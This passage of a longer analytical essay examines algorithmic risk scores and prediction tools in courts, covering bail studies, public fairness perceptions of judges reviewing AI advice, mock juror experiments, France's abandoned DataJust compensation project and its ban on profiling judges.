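| What changes the judge's response | Formula for *J* | *J* in the trial | *J* in full use | Decisions changed per 100 scored cases |
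|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing scores more often | 0.2 + 0.5 × share of cases with a score | 0.45 | 0.70 | 9 in the trial, 14 in full use |
| Seeing more "high risk" labels | 0.8 − share of cases with that label | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12 in the trial, 8 in full use |
| Seeing more errors | 0.8 − share of cases with an error | 0.65 | 0.50 | 13 in the trial, 10 in full use |

The trial would underestimate the effect in the first row and overestimate it in the other two. All three may operate at once, so nobody can tell from the Dane County result alone whether the PSA would have a larger or smaller effect if the judge saw it every day.

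The third version needs a qualification for bail, because a judge finds out about an error only after releasing someone. The errors that damage a judge's trust will therefore mostly be low scores for people who went on to offend, while unnecessary warnings go unnoticed. Over time, a judge might come to discount low scores more than high ones, and become harsher.

The remedy is to show judges risk scores in different shares of their cases. Some judges would see scores in a quarter of their cases, some in half and some in all, and researchers could check whether judges' responses change with the share. Economists use this kind of design to study job programmes, but Raji and Liu note that it is still rare in research on algorithmic advice. The design needs many judges, and Dane County had too few.

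Their argument also limits how far the American results apply to China. Shenzhen's judges use the software in nearly every case, and prosecutors in Shanghai found it hard to depart from a predicted sentence if they saw it first. Results from one American judge, who saw a score in every second case, are a poor guide to how either group decides.

### What judges do without a score

A risk score has to be compared with the judge's own judgment, which has well-documented faults. Experiments in *Man and machine* show that professional judges are influenced by anchors, favour their own group and treat women more leniently. In hindsight, they also overestimate how predictable events were. Some judges commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end. A judge who has just granted several asylum claims is then slightly more likely to refuse the next one, whatever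 its merits.

Judges also use less information than they think. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5 per cent of the participants decided. A 1975 study found that bail decisions depended almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, although the judges said they considered the defendant's job, record and ties to the area. If such a judge no longer had a risk score, the main advice left would come from the prosecutor, who is a party to the case.

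The strongest evidence that software could help is a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. Their model estimated each defendant's risk of failing on bail, mainly by missing a court date. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent estimated risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut failures by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures.

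Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, which amounts to legal judgment prediction. Releasing people according to those predictions would have led to fewer failures than the judges' own decisions did, probably because the model learned the judges' general policy without the distractions of a particular day. Predicting what judges usually do can therefore improve on a single judge's decision when the errors are random, but not when judges share them.

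These gains come from simulations in which no judge had to act on the model's advice. Results from real courts are much smaller or less certain. A 2019 analysis combined 22 studies of risk tools and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37 per cent. If half of all defendants went to jail before, about 39 per cent would afterwards, which is a considerable change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysis rated the evidence as weak.

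Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. A court could give its better judges more freedom if it could identify them, but that would take years of outcome data, and few judges would welcome being ranked.

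Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most, and that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias. The first conclusion fits the studies, but the second goes somewhat too far. Albright's marginal cases show that advice can move undecided judges a good deal, and an average over all cases understates this effect because most cases are not close.

### Whether bail may depend on a probability

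D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, holds that bail cannot rest on probability scores. Showing that the scores are accurate would not answer his objection.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool puts a woman in a group of whom 30 per cent miss their hearings. If the court detains the whole group, 70 of every 100 people lose their liberty, and perhaps a job or a home, although they would have come back. The tool's estimate was accurate, yet none of the 70 can show that the court was wrong about them. A judge who hears that the woman has a sick child and has attended every previous hearing is at least considering her own circumstances.

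Judges also make predictions, which complicates the objection. In the courts Kleinberg and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. A judge who detains someone on that ground is acting on a probability, even if nobody writes it down, and an unwritten estimate is harder to challenge than a printed one. Taken strictly, the objection would rule out detaining people for what they might do, whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction.

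A narrower version, which is easier to apply, would let a low score count in favour of release but require evidence about the particular person before a court could detain anyone. The woman with the sick child could then benefit from a good score without risking jail because of a bad one. Virginia's scheme for low-risk offenders started from a similar idea, but Brooks's score led to a longer recommended sentence, so the restriction would have to be written into law, with a right of appeal.

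## Public trust when a judge consults an algorithm

Courts also need the confidence of people who have no case before them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In the paper's own experiments, participants rated a robot judge as less fair than a human one in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing cases. The difference in average ratings, called the human-AI fairness gap, narrowed when the parties had a hearing or when people could interpret the robot judge's decision.

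In Shanghai and Virginia, though, a judge consults the software and then decides. A later study tested how people see that arrangement.

### A brief review is enough

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, using the same three kinds of case. The University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), which announced a talk on the study, lists the courts that participants rated. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of these:

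- an algorithm with no human oversight;
- a judge with no algorithm, who reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly;
- a judge who had an algorithm's advice, and again reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly.

Participants rated procedural fairness, meaning the fairness of how a court reaches a decision rather than of the decision itself. As in the earlier study, they rated the algorithm as less fair than the human judge. The gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the review was brief.

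The study was large enough to give some confidence in its finding that thorough review made no difference. If participants were divided evenly among the five versions, about 1,530 people rated each one, which is enough to detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If thorough review had a large effect, it would probably have shown up.

The result is still puzzling because Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had traced the original gap more to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to a wish to speak or be understood. If people think a robot judge is careless, a hurried human should reassure them less than a careful one. Perhaps they assume that any human would notice an outrageous decision, or they mainly want somebody to hold responsible.

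The amount of human involvement did matter in another study, *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, in which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People gave the highest ratings to a machine with a lot of human involvement, above even a human deciding alone. They rated a machine with little human involvement about as highly as the human alone, so a small human role was again enough to bring the machine's ratings level with a human's.

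Older results are less consistent. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, includes a study in which human oversight raised fairness ratings, but not to the level of a purely human decision. In another study, people thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones when the stakes in health or justice were high.

Some of the gap comes from the label alone. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people rated identical assessments as less fair when they thought an algorithm had made them. People can therefore underrate software, as well as overrate a court that adds a human.

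### Who was less reassured

Adding a judge to the algorithm closed the gap in ratings between the algorithm and the human court completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. For example, if a group rated the human court 5 out of 7 and the algorithm 3, the gap would close completely if the group rated the judge with an algorithm 5, and partly if that rating fell between 3 and 5.

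Descriptions of this result changed as the study developed. An early summary, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reported that the gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than among White participants. The Hong Kong announcement reported that Black participants gave the judge with an algorithm lower fairness ratings than White participants did. The published abstract narrows the exception to Black liberals. These statements may all be true, but a finding about one part of a sample needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

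One possible explanation is that people who already doubt human judges are less reassured by a human judge's involvement. American courts give them some reason for doubt. When the tool recommended probation, Virginia's judges refused it more often to Black defendants. If that explanation is right, the participants who were hardest to reassure may have had a more accurate view of what a human reviewer adds.

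### The incentive to use a token human

A court could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate by adding a judge who barely checks it, a danger that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call "human-washing."

Suppose an algorithm gives bad advice in 100 of 1,000 cases. Judges who spend 30 minutes on each case might catch 80 of the errors, while judges who spend two minutes might catch 5.

| | Thorough review | Brief review |
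|---|---|---|
| Judges' time | 500 hours | 33 hours |
| Errors caught | 80 | 5 |
| People left with a wrong result | 20 | 95 |

If the public rates the two courts as equally fair, the second saves 467 hours without losing any approval. A growing backlog could turn a thorough review into a brief one over a few years without anyone planning it, and surveys of public trust would not detect the change.

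The *Introduction* (2026) to an issue of the law journal *Amicus Curiae* describes an article which argues that decisions shared between humans and AI are a more insidious threat to judgment than full automation, because they are harder to detect. Shared decisions do seem harder to detect, but it doesn't follow that they are worse overall, because a judge who really checks the AI's advice protects people in a way that a fully automated court cannot.

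Written reasons can also win approval. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, studied decisions by public bodies and found that sufficiently individual reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap between them. Such reasons are valuable if they are true, because the person can check them for mistakes, but a language model can also write them for a wrong decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, link the right to an explanation to the value of contesting a decision. By that standard, an explanation fails if it gives a defendant nothing to dispute, even if he is satisfied with it.

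### Mock jurors in Japan

Rating a court that consults an AI is different from deciding whether to follow the AI's advice. In Japan, lay people sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the verdict and the sentence. Their response to an AI's opinion could therefore directly affect how long someone spends in prison.

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, recruited 1,735 people for one online experiment and 1,731 for another. Each participant read about a killing and learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law disagreed. Half were told that the judge favoured prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the rest were told the reverse. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

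The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant was. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother, who either had terminal cancer and wanted to die or was pressing him to leave the house. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the human judge in the sympathetic cases, where understanding a person's feelings seems most important.

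The defendant's circumstances changed the average answer by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second, but whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no detectable difference. Watamura and colleagues conclude that people may defer to judges and AI equally.

The design cannot separate that from ignoring both. Let *j* be the pull of the judge's advice on a juror's answer and *m* the pull of the AI's. When the judge recommends prison and the AI does not, the answer moves by *j* − *m*. When they swap, it moves by *m* − *j*. The experiment measures the difference between the two:

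(*j* − *m*) − (*m* − *j*) = 2(*j* − *m*)

This is zero if the judge and the AI both influence jurors strongly and equally, and also if neither influences them at all. The two possibilities have very different consequences for a defendant, because jurors who ignore advice would not be misled by a faulty AI. Researchers would need cases in which the judge and the AI agree, or in which jurors hear from only one of them, to tell these possibilities apart.

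Watamura and colleagues also excluded anyone who got any of three questions about the story wrong, which considerably reduced the samples, to 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second. They calculated that samples of this size could detect only effects equivalent to about 0.4 points or more on the scale. Real lay judges deliberate together, with the professional judge in the room, which may give the judge's opinion much more weight than it has as a sentence on a screen.

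Watamura and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of their own in which people watched clips of trials. They trusted a robot judge that expressed empathy with the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge, and accepted its sentence as readily. A machine can easily express empathy, so a court might be able to win trust this way without involving a human even nominally.

### Warning people that the advice may be biased

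If people accept advice too easily, a court could show them how biased the source of the advice is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 non-expert Americans, half Black and half White.

Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS. The researchers had altered the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that showed how biased the AI was and against whom. The order of these stages varied.

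People were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three stages, so neither the recommendations nor the charts made them more accurate. This is unsurprising, because the recommendations were simulated and balanced to carry no information, and the charts came from a random number generator.

However, Daish and colleagues report that people became fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with both recommendations and the charts.

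Most or all of that fall could come from the number of decisions. With 8 decisions, a participant judges four Black and four White candidates, so a single mistake lowers accuracy for one group by 25 percentage points. An unbiased person will usually show some difference by chance, and more decisions will shrink it. The table compares the reported differences with those expected from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time whatever the candidate's race.

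| Stage | Decisions per racial group | Difference expected by luck | Difference reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 19 points | 17 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 16 | 14 points | 11 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions in each stage would not distort their results, but the calculation above suggests they would. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would show which is right.

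Another reported benefit was a rise in the share of parole refusals that were correct, from 45 per cent without AI to 63 per cent with the charts. The 45 per cent figure is odd because half of the candidates had reoffended, so a group that is right 60 per cent of the time overall must be right in more than half of its refusals. The low figure probably comes from averaging the percentages of individuals, some of whom refused parole once or never.

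The charts had little effect on how often participants followed the recommendations, which were no better than a coin toss. Participants agreed with the recommendation 58.9 per cent of the time without a chart and 56.6 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, participants deferred to the recommendation in only about 18 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed without a chart, and about 13 per cent with one.

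The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent of the time. A parole board that misread the direction could correct for bias against the wrong group.

### What people fear losing

Average ratings don't explain why people object. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans to rate human and automated decisions in one of four settings and give their reasons.

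| Setting | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 46% | 33% |
| Mortgage | 73% | 46% |
| Job application | 76% | 44% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

Prison sentencing had the lowest ratings for both. In this survey a company made the decisions, with its employees judging each person's risk, so the low rating for human sentencing may be weak evidence of how people view judges.

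In the mortgage setting, participants feared being charged more because of how other borrowers had behaved. A young adult, an immigrant or a gig worker may have a short credit history and still be a safe borrower, but software that treats a short history as a risk will assign them a higher interest rate. Participants also worried that a system trained on past loans would repeat past discrimination and make it look neutral.

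The study's title comes from a participant in the prison setting who feared that software would not recognise that someone had changed. This fear is close to Chandrachud's objection to deciding bail by probability, but it also concerns how people change over time. A criminal record only grows, so the data may contain little evidence that a person has stopped offending. Others in the prison setting feared that nobody would notice wrong information, or that they could not appeal a score they did not understand.

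People also saw flaws in human decision-makers. They mentioned employees' moods, pressure to meet quotas, and the possibility that someone deciding a sentence had a relative who was a victim of crime. They valued a person's ability to consider facts outside the file, but a judge who spends two minutes on a case will rarely use it.

Minority participants found automated sentencing less acceptable than other participants did, which fits the doubts of Black liberals in the fairness-gap study. But this was one of 24 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong in that many.

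Public preferences are also an uncertain guide to what is just. When participants had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment in the prison setting, 80 per cent put accuracy first, and 45 per cent accepted strong favouritism towards one group. Some reasoned that favouring a group is better than marginalising one, although shorter sentences for some people mean relatively longer ones for the rest. The survey used hair colour to represent bias, and participants might have answered differently about a system that favoured white defendants.

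### Evidence that a judge really reviews the advice

People trust a court when they believe its procedure is fair, but the court deserves that trust when the procedure protects them. Technical tests of the model only partly show whether the procedure protects people, because they don't cover how the judge uses the model's output.

The simplest figure to publish is how often judges depart from the software's advice, but it can mislead because it doesn't show whether they were right to depart. Suppose two courts each hear 1,000 cases, and in each court the software is wrong in 100 cases and judges depart from its advice in 60. Both courts would report the same rate, 6 per cent. In the first court, judges correct 45 errors and reject 15 correct recommendations, which leaves 70 wrong results. In the second, they correct 10 errors and reject 50 correct recommendations, which leaves 140, more than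 if they had always followed the software.

To distinguish them, a court would have to publish:

- the judge's provisional decision, recorded before the output appeared, and how often it changed afterwards;
- the time judges spent on the original evidence, as well as on the software's summary;
- the share of the software's errors that judges caught, and the share of its correct outputs that they spoiled;
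- the same figures by race, sex and wealth, since an average can hide a group that review doesn't protect.

The third item is the most informative and the hardest to obtain, because someone outside the court has to decide which outputs were wrong. Outside reviewers could do this through a blind review of a random sample, which would also suit Shenzhen's judgments. They would agree more often about whether a document was missed than about the right length of a prison sentence.

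The sample would also have to be large. If the software is wrong in one case out of ten, a sample of 200 contains about 20 errors. If judges caught 45 per cent of those, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 would take roughly 950 cases. An easier method is to plant known errors in practice files and count how many judges notice. This would put no real defendant at risk, but judges who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual.

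Publishing error rates might not change public opinion much, since participants in the fairness-gap experiments rated a court with a brief review as highly as one with a thorough review. The figures would be more useful to defence lawyers, journalists and appeal courts, who have the time and motive to read them. A court could stake its reputation on them by announcing that it will suspend the software if judges catch fewer than a stated share of planted errors. That would give people who never read the figures some reason to believe that judges were checking the software's output.

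## France: a compensation algorithm and a ban on profiling judges

A court can measure how carefully its judges check software only in cases that reach a judge. Many injury victims settle with an insurer before then, and a predicted award can influence the settlement without anyone in court seeing it. In 2020, France's Ministry of Justice began DataJust, a project to build an official tool partly for these negotiations, but abandoned it within two years. Parliament had already made it a crime to use judges' names to predict their decisions.

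### An official guide to what an injury is worth

In March 2017, the ministry published a draft reform of civil liability, the law on who must pay for harm. The ministry wanted people with similar injuries to receive similar compensation. *DataJust* (2022), a presentation by its civil law department (the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau), describes one proposed way to achieve this, a free official guide to compensation that victims, insurers, lawyers and judges could all consult.

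The government authorised the work in the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020). The decree gave the ministry two years to develop an algorithm that would:

- evaluate public policy on liability;
- produce an indicative guide to compensation for bodily injury;
- help parties estimate what a victim could receive, so that more of them would settle;
- inform judges who decide such claims.

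The data came from appeal decisions that civil and administrative courts issued from 2017 to 2019. For each kind of harm, the algorithm would record what the victim claimed, what the other side offered and what the court awarded. The decree also covered victims' dates of birth, injuries, medical histories, earnings and any criminal convictions. The courts removed the parties' names before sending the decisions to the ministry.

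Victims could ask to see or correct their data, but they could not object to its use. The ministry also did not have to tell them it was using their cases, because the decree treated contacting them all as a disproportionate effort. Most victims therefore had little use for the right to correct errors, because they had no reason to suspect the ministry held their data.

### The objections

French law entitles victims to full compensation, which should put them as nearly as possible in the position they would have been in without the accident. In *Décret « DataJust » du 27 mars 2020*, a written question to the justice minister, O'Petit warned that a guide derived from past awards might not meet that standard. Suppose two people have similar scars, and a judge who heard them both would award €80,000 to the one who suffered more and €40,000 to the other. A guide that gives the average of €60,000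 for such scars would undercompensate the first person by €20,000 and overcompensate the second by the same amount.

The ministry replied in May 2020 that the guide would be purely indicative and that victims would still be compensated in full. It pointed out that lawyers and judges already used various unofficial guides. It also said the guide would cover only non-financial harm, such as pain and disfigurement. An average is easier to defend for such harm, because receipts can't establish the amount and a judge can hardly set one without thinking of other cases. But the decree did not limit the guide to non-financial harm, and its data included lost earnings and the cost of care.

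The national bar council, the Conseil national des barreaux, did not oppose the idea in principle. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, quotes Sophie Ferry, who chaired one of its commissions, objecting that the project did not guarantee people's rights and that the ministry had not involved the bar. France's data protection authority warned before the decree that discriminatory practices could bias the algorithm, according to Le Monde du Droit's *Datajust ou la loi de l'algorithme* (2022).

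La Quadrature du Net, an association that campaigns for digital rights, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree. In *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief for the association dated four days before the hearing, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021) argued that the decree's purposes were too vague. The association also argued that these purposes were incompatible with the one for which the courts had collected the data, which was to let judges look up case law. The ministry had defended the range of data by telling the court that it needed every category to find out which ones the algorithm could do without. The association replied that the ministry was admitting it did not know whether the data were necessary.

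Both positions have merit. Developers often cannot tell which details matter until they have tried them, but that reasoning would justify collecting almost anything. The ministry could have reduced the problem by first testing all the categories on a small sample.

The Conseil d'État dismissed the challenge on 30 December 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in French personal injury claims*, a summary by the law firm Weightmans. The court stressed that the project was still experimental and did not find the data collection disproportionate. The data still included dates of birth and family ties, and Le Monde du Droit explains that data protection law therefore still applied. Weightmans overstates how far identifying details were removed when it calls the data anonymised.

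The ruling allowed the ministry to develop the algorithm, but left for later the questions of whether its figures would be accurate and how insurers might use them. The ministry had promised a second decree, with a new consultation, before it released anything to the public.

### Why the ministry stopped

The government never issued the second decree. ActuIA, citing the magazine *Acteurs Publics*, reported that the ministry had decided on 13 January 2022 to abandon DataJust, two weeks after winning in court. The ministry had not confirmed this at the time. On 21 June 2022, at a meeting on injury law, its civil law department officially explained that it could not guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques available.

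The Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau had one data scientist and six lawyers who labelled judgments by hand. Each judgment contained many details to extract, and the number of suitable judgments was limited. Some judgments omitted the victim's date of birth or the severity rating for a type of harm. Others awarded money for types of harm not on the standard French list.

The sum at the end of a judgment could also mislead. Suppose a doctor's delay cost a patient two thirds of her chance of avoiding an injury that the court values at €60,000. The court awards her €40,000. Software that treats the award as the value of the injury will estimate €40,000 for a cyclist with the same injury, although the driver who hit her was entirely at fault. The team handled such cases by entering the amount the victim would have received without the reduction, but this required people to read the judgments,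 a task meant for the software.

Another weakness, according to ActuIA, is that the data left out first-instance decisions. People appeal when they think a judgment is wrong, so appeal decisions may include few of the ordinary awards that both sides accepted. An insurer and a victim negotiating an ordinary claim would then have received figures based on unusual cases.

The ministry was right not to release a guide it did not trust, but it gave no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far DataJust fell short. In *Justice prédictive DataJust*, another written question in parliament, Hetzel (2022) asked why the project had ended, what it had cost, and whether the ministry meant to keep data that the decree required it to erase. The question lapsed without a published answer when the parliamentary term ended.

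### How a wrong figure changes a settlement

The cyclist's claim shows what such an error could cost. Suppose a court would award her €60,000 on average, and each side would spend €10,000 on a trial. She expects to net €50,000 from a trial, so she should refuse any lower offer. The insurer expects a trial to cost it €70,000, so it should pay anything up to that. They can settle anywhere between the two sums.

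Now a tool predicts an award of €40,000. The result depends on who believes it.

| Who relies on the tool | Lowest offer she accepts | Highest sum the insurer pays | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €50,000 | €70,000 | They settle between the two |
| Both | €30,000 | €50,000 | They settle between the two |
| Only the cyclist | €30,000 | €70,000 | They settle, perhaps for little more than €30,000 |
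| Only the insurer | €50,000 | €50,000 | They have almost no room to settle and may go to court |

If both sides rely on the tool and settle at the midpoint, she receives €40,000 instead of €60,000. Even the best settlement in the new range leaves her no better off than she could expect to be after a trial.

In general, the two sides can settle as long as

claimant's estimate − insurer's estimate ≤ claimant's costs + insurer's costs

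Here, the costs add up to €20,000. If only the insurer used a tool that predicted €35,000, the two sides' estimates would differ by €25,000, which is more than the costs, so the case would go to court, where a judge could award the full €60,000. When both sides use the same tool, they agree on its prediction, and an error that a trial would have exposed goes unnoticed. Therefore, a single trusted source of predictions is more dangerous in this respect than several competing ones.

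No judge decided the cyclist's case, so no judgment will correct the tool, and her €40,000 will not enter an archive of judgments. When the developers retrain the tool on cases that did go to court, they will not learn from those cases that she should have received more.

### When a reference figure protects the claimant

The developers of DataJust wanted victims to be able to compare an insurer's offer with what a court might award. An insurer handles thousands of claims and knows roughly what they are worth, while most victims negotiate only once.

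Suppose the cyclist has no lawyer and guesses that her claim is worth €25,000. After subtracting the cost of a trial, she would accept anything above €15,000. The insurer knows that courts award about €60,000. It offers €20,000, and she accepts. With an accurate official figure, she would have refused anything below €50,000. Even with the mistaken figure of €40,000, she would have held out for at least €30,000, 50% more than she got.

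The same flawed tool can therefore help people who know very little and harm those who already have good advice. A free public guide would mostly reach the first group, while a subscription product for lawyers and insurers would mostly reach the second. This is the best argument for a state project like DataJust. It holds even if the figures are imperfect, but not if they are consistently low, because lawyers and insurers would use a free guide too.

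Information also does not correct unequal bargaining power. Soulier Avocats' *DataJust*, a law firm's comment on the decree, argues that a clearly unbalanced negotiation may leave a victim much worse off than a decision by an impartial third party would. If the cyclist cannot work and waiting for a trial would cost her another €15,000 in rent and debts, she will accept €35,000 even though she knows exactly what her claim is worth.

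### The private market

Since the ministry withdrew, French lawyers and insurers who want a forecast have had to use private products. IERDJ (2025), the French institute for research on law and justice, lists Predictice and Doctrine as analytical search engines, and Case Law Analytics, JurisData Analytics and LegalMetrics among the decision-support tools. Weightmans mentions Quantum, a company whose algorithm calculates injury compensation for legal professionals. Petitprez and Bigot explain in *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l'évaluation du dommage corporel* that such software reads past decisions automatically, calculates probabilities and gives a range of compensation for each kind of harm.

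A range shows uncertainty that a single sum leaves out, but private developers work from the same judgments that caused the ministry's project to fail, with the same missing details and reduced awards. They may have solved the problem with better models or more staff, but customers can find out only if the company publishes its errors. Even then, a good score on finished judgments would not be enough to prove it, as the Strasbourg studies showed.

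Lawyers have had trouble judging these products themselves. The Conseil national des barreaux (2020) commissioned a consulting firm, Sopra Steria Next, to compare the "predictive justice" products sold in France and abroad and find out how they worked and whether they were useful to lawyers. The appeal courts of Douai and Rennes tested a prediction tool in 2017, and *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2020), an article on a ministerial answer to parliament, reports that the tool did not suit the courts' needs.

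French courts still made little use of AI when Dartigue, Durand-Jamis and Sontag-Koenig (2025) reviewed them for the European Union's rights agency in *Digitalising Justice*. The tools being planned were mainly for administrative tasks. The ministry prioritised supervising private products, and preferred to write a charter for their use rather than develop its own tools. Dartigue and colleagues also found some reluctance within the justice system, over both the tools' reliability and the relationship between public bodies and private companies.

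That is a large change from 2020, when the ministry wanted to produce the figures itself. The policy is understandable after DataJust, but it gives claimants less protection than the original plan. The ministry had to publish a decree, consult the data protection authority and defend itself in court before it had a working product, and it would have needed a second decree to release one. Data protection law also applies to companies, but they can sell forecasts without any of these steps. A charter could narrow the difference if it required companies to test their forecasts on new cases and publish the results. If it covers only courts and lawyers, it will not affect the software insurers use to prepare offers.

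An older French law does restrict courts directly. It bars them from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This could prevent a judge from basing a sentence on a personality score. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government called the law the main guarantee against fully algorithmic justice. The law does not help the cyclist, because a settlement is not a court decision and the tool evaluates her injury rather than her personality.

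### The ban on profiling judges

The state has been stricter with forecasts about judges. Article 33 of the justice reform of 23 March 2019 provides for courts to publish their decisions. It also forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices.

The two parts are connected because a company needs judges' decisions in bulk to profile them on a large scale. Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2021-1276 du 30 septembre 2021* (2021), which set up databases of decisions at the two highest courts, cites Article 33 among its legal sources.

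Violating Article 33 carries the Criminal Code's penalties for unlawful data collection. An individual risks up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, and a company risks a fine of up to five times that amount. Because the ban includes the words "or effect", a company would break the law if its product compared named judges, even if it said it only wanted to improve its forecasts.

Companies may still compare courts, for example by reporting that one appeal court awards more for a broken leg than another, provided that this does not amount to profiling an identifiable judge. If one judge in a court would award the cyclist €40,000 and another €80,000, a lawful product can show her the €60,000 average, but not which judge is likely to award her more.

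The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, upheld the ban in March 2019. It accepted that parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead parties to choose their court strategically or otherwise disrupt the work of the courts. Public rankings may also influence how judges decide cases. For example, a judge whom the media call the most lenient in France might give a defendant a longer sentence to change that reputation.

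Rankings are also easy to get wrong. Suppose 50 judges are equally strict, and each decides 40 similar appeals with an even chance of allowing each one. The standard deviation of a judge's success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079

The highest and lowest of 50 such rates will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 36 percentage points. A newspaper could report that one judge allows 68 per cent of appeals and another 32 per cent, even though the whole difference is due to chance. Real judges also receive different kinds of cases. When three French judges decide together, they issue a single judgment and do not publish their votes, so an analyst cannot tell which judges favoured the result.

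However, these arguments are much stronger against bad statistics than against statistics in general. With 400 comparable cases per judge, luck would explain a gap of only about 11 points. If the gap were still 36 points, the outcome would depend heavily on which judge heard the case, and people with cases before that court would have good reason to want to know this. Article 33 makes no exception for careful research or for journalism.

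Much of the American evidence on risk scores, including RAND's study of pretrial release, came from comparing judges. Researchers who used judges' names from published French decisions to make a similar comparison could be committing a crime, even if they never published the names.

The ban also does not affect what lawyers learn from experience. An insurer's lawyers who appear before the same judge every month learn how generous that judge is. The cyclist has one case and no such experience, so a public profile could have given her some of what the insurer already knows.

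A narrower law could meet most of these concerns. Parliament could keep the ban on selling or publishing profiles of named judges, but let approved researchers study differences between judges identified only by code numbers. The researchers could report, for example, that awards for the same injury vary by €40,000 within one court, without exposing any judge to personal attack. The court's leadership would have to explain the variation, and claimants would know that an average award hides it.

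### Who answers to someone who accepted too little

Suppose the cyclist settles for €40,000 and later discovers that courts usually award €60,000. A settlement normally ends the dispute, so she can't just ask a judge for the rest. The French Insurance Code gives road accident victims 15 days to withdraw from a settlement, which helps only if she discovers the shortfall in that time. A judge who sets an award can also penalise an insurer whose offer was plainly too low, but no judge sets her award because she settled.

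The insurer will say that its offer was in line with the forecast and that she accepted it. The company that produced the forecast has a contract with the insurer or her lawyer, but not with her. It probably described its figure as an estimate.

Her lawyer has the clearest duty to her. A lawyer who repeated the €40,000 figure without checking the cases behind it may be liable for negligent advice, although the client would have to prove that competent advice would have brought her more. If she had no lawyer, in practice she has nobody to hold responsible, and people without lawyers are the most likely to trust such a figure.

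With an official guide, she could at least have identified the ministry as its source. According to the same ministerial answer, a 2016 law requires public algorithms to be transparent, so she might also have learned how the ministry reached its figure. That would not have guaranteed her any money, because the ministry had said from the start that the guide was only indicative.

The insurer can best prevent the error because it chooses the tool and profits when the figure is too low. Parliament could require any insurer that bases an offer on a prediction to state the predicted sum in the offer, list the judgments behind it and take responsibility for misleading comparisons. The cyclist, or an adviser at a free legal clinic, could then see that the €40,000 was based on judgments in which patients received only two thirds of the value of their injuries, and ask for the missing third.

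## European Union law: when a score counts as a decision

If the cyclist complains about her €40,000, the insurer can blame the forecast, and the forecasting company can reply that the insurer made the offer. European Union law has dealt with a similar problem in consumer credit, where one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

### A refused loan

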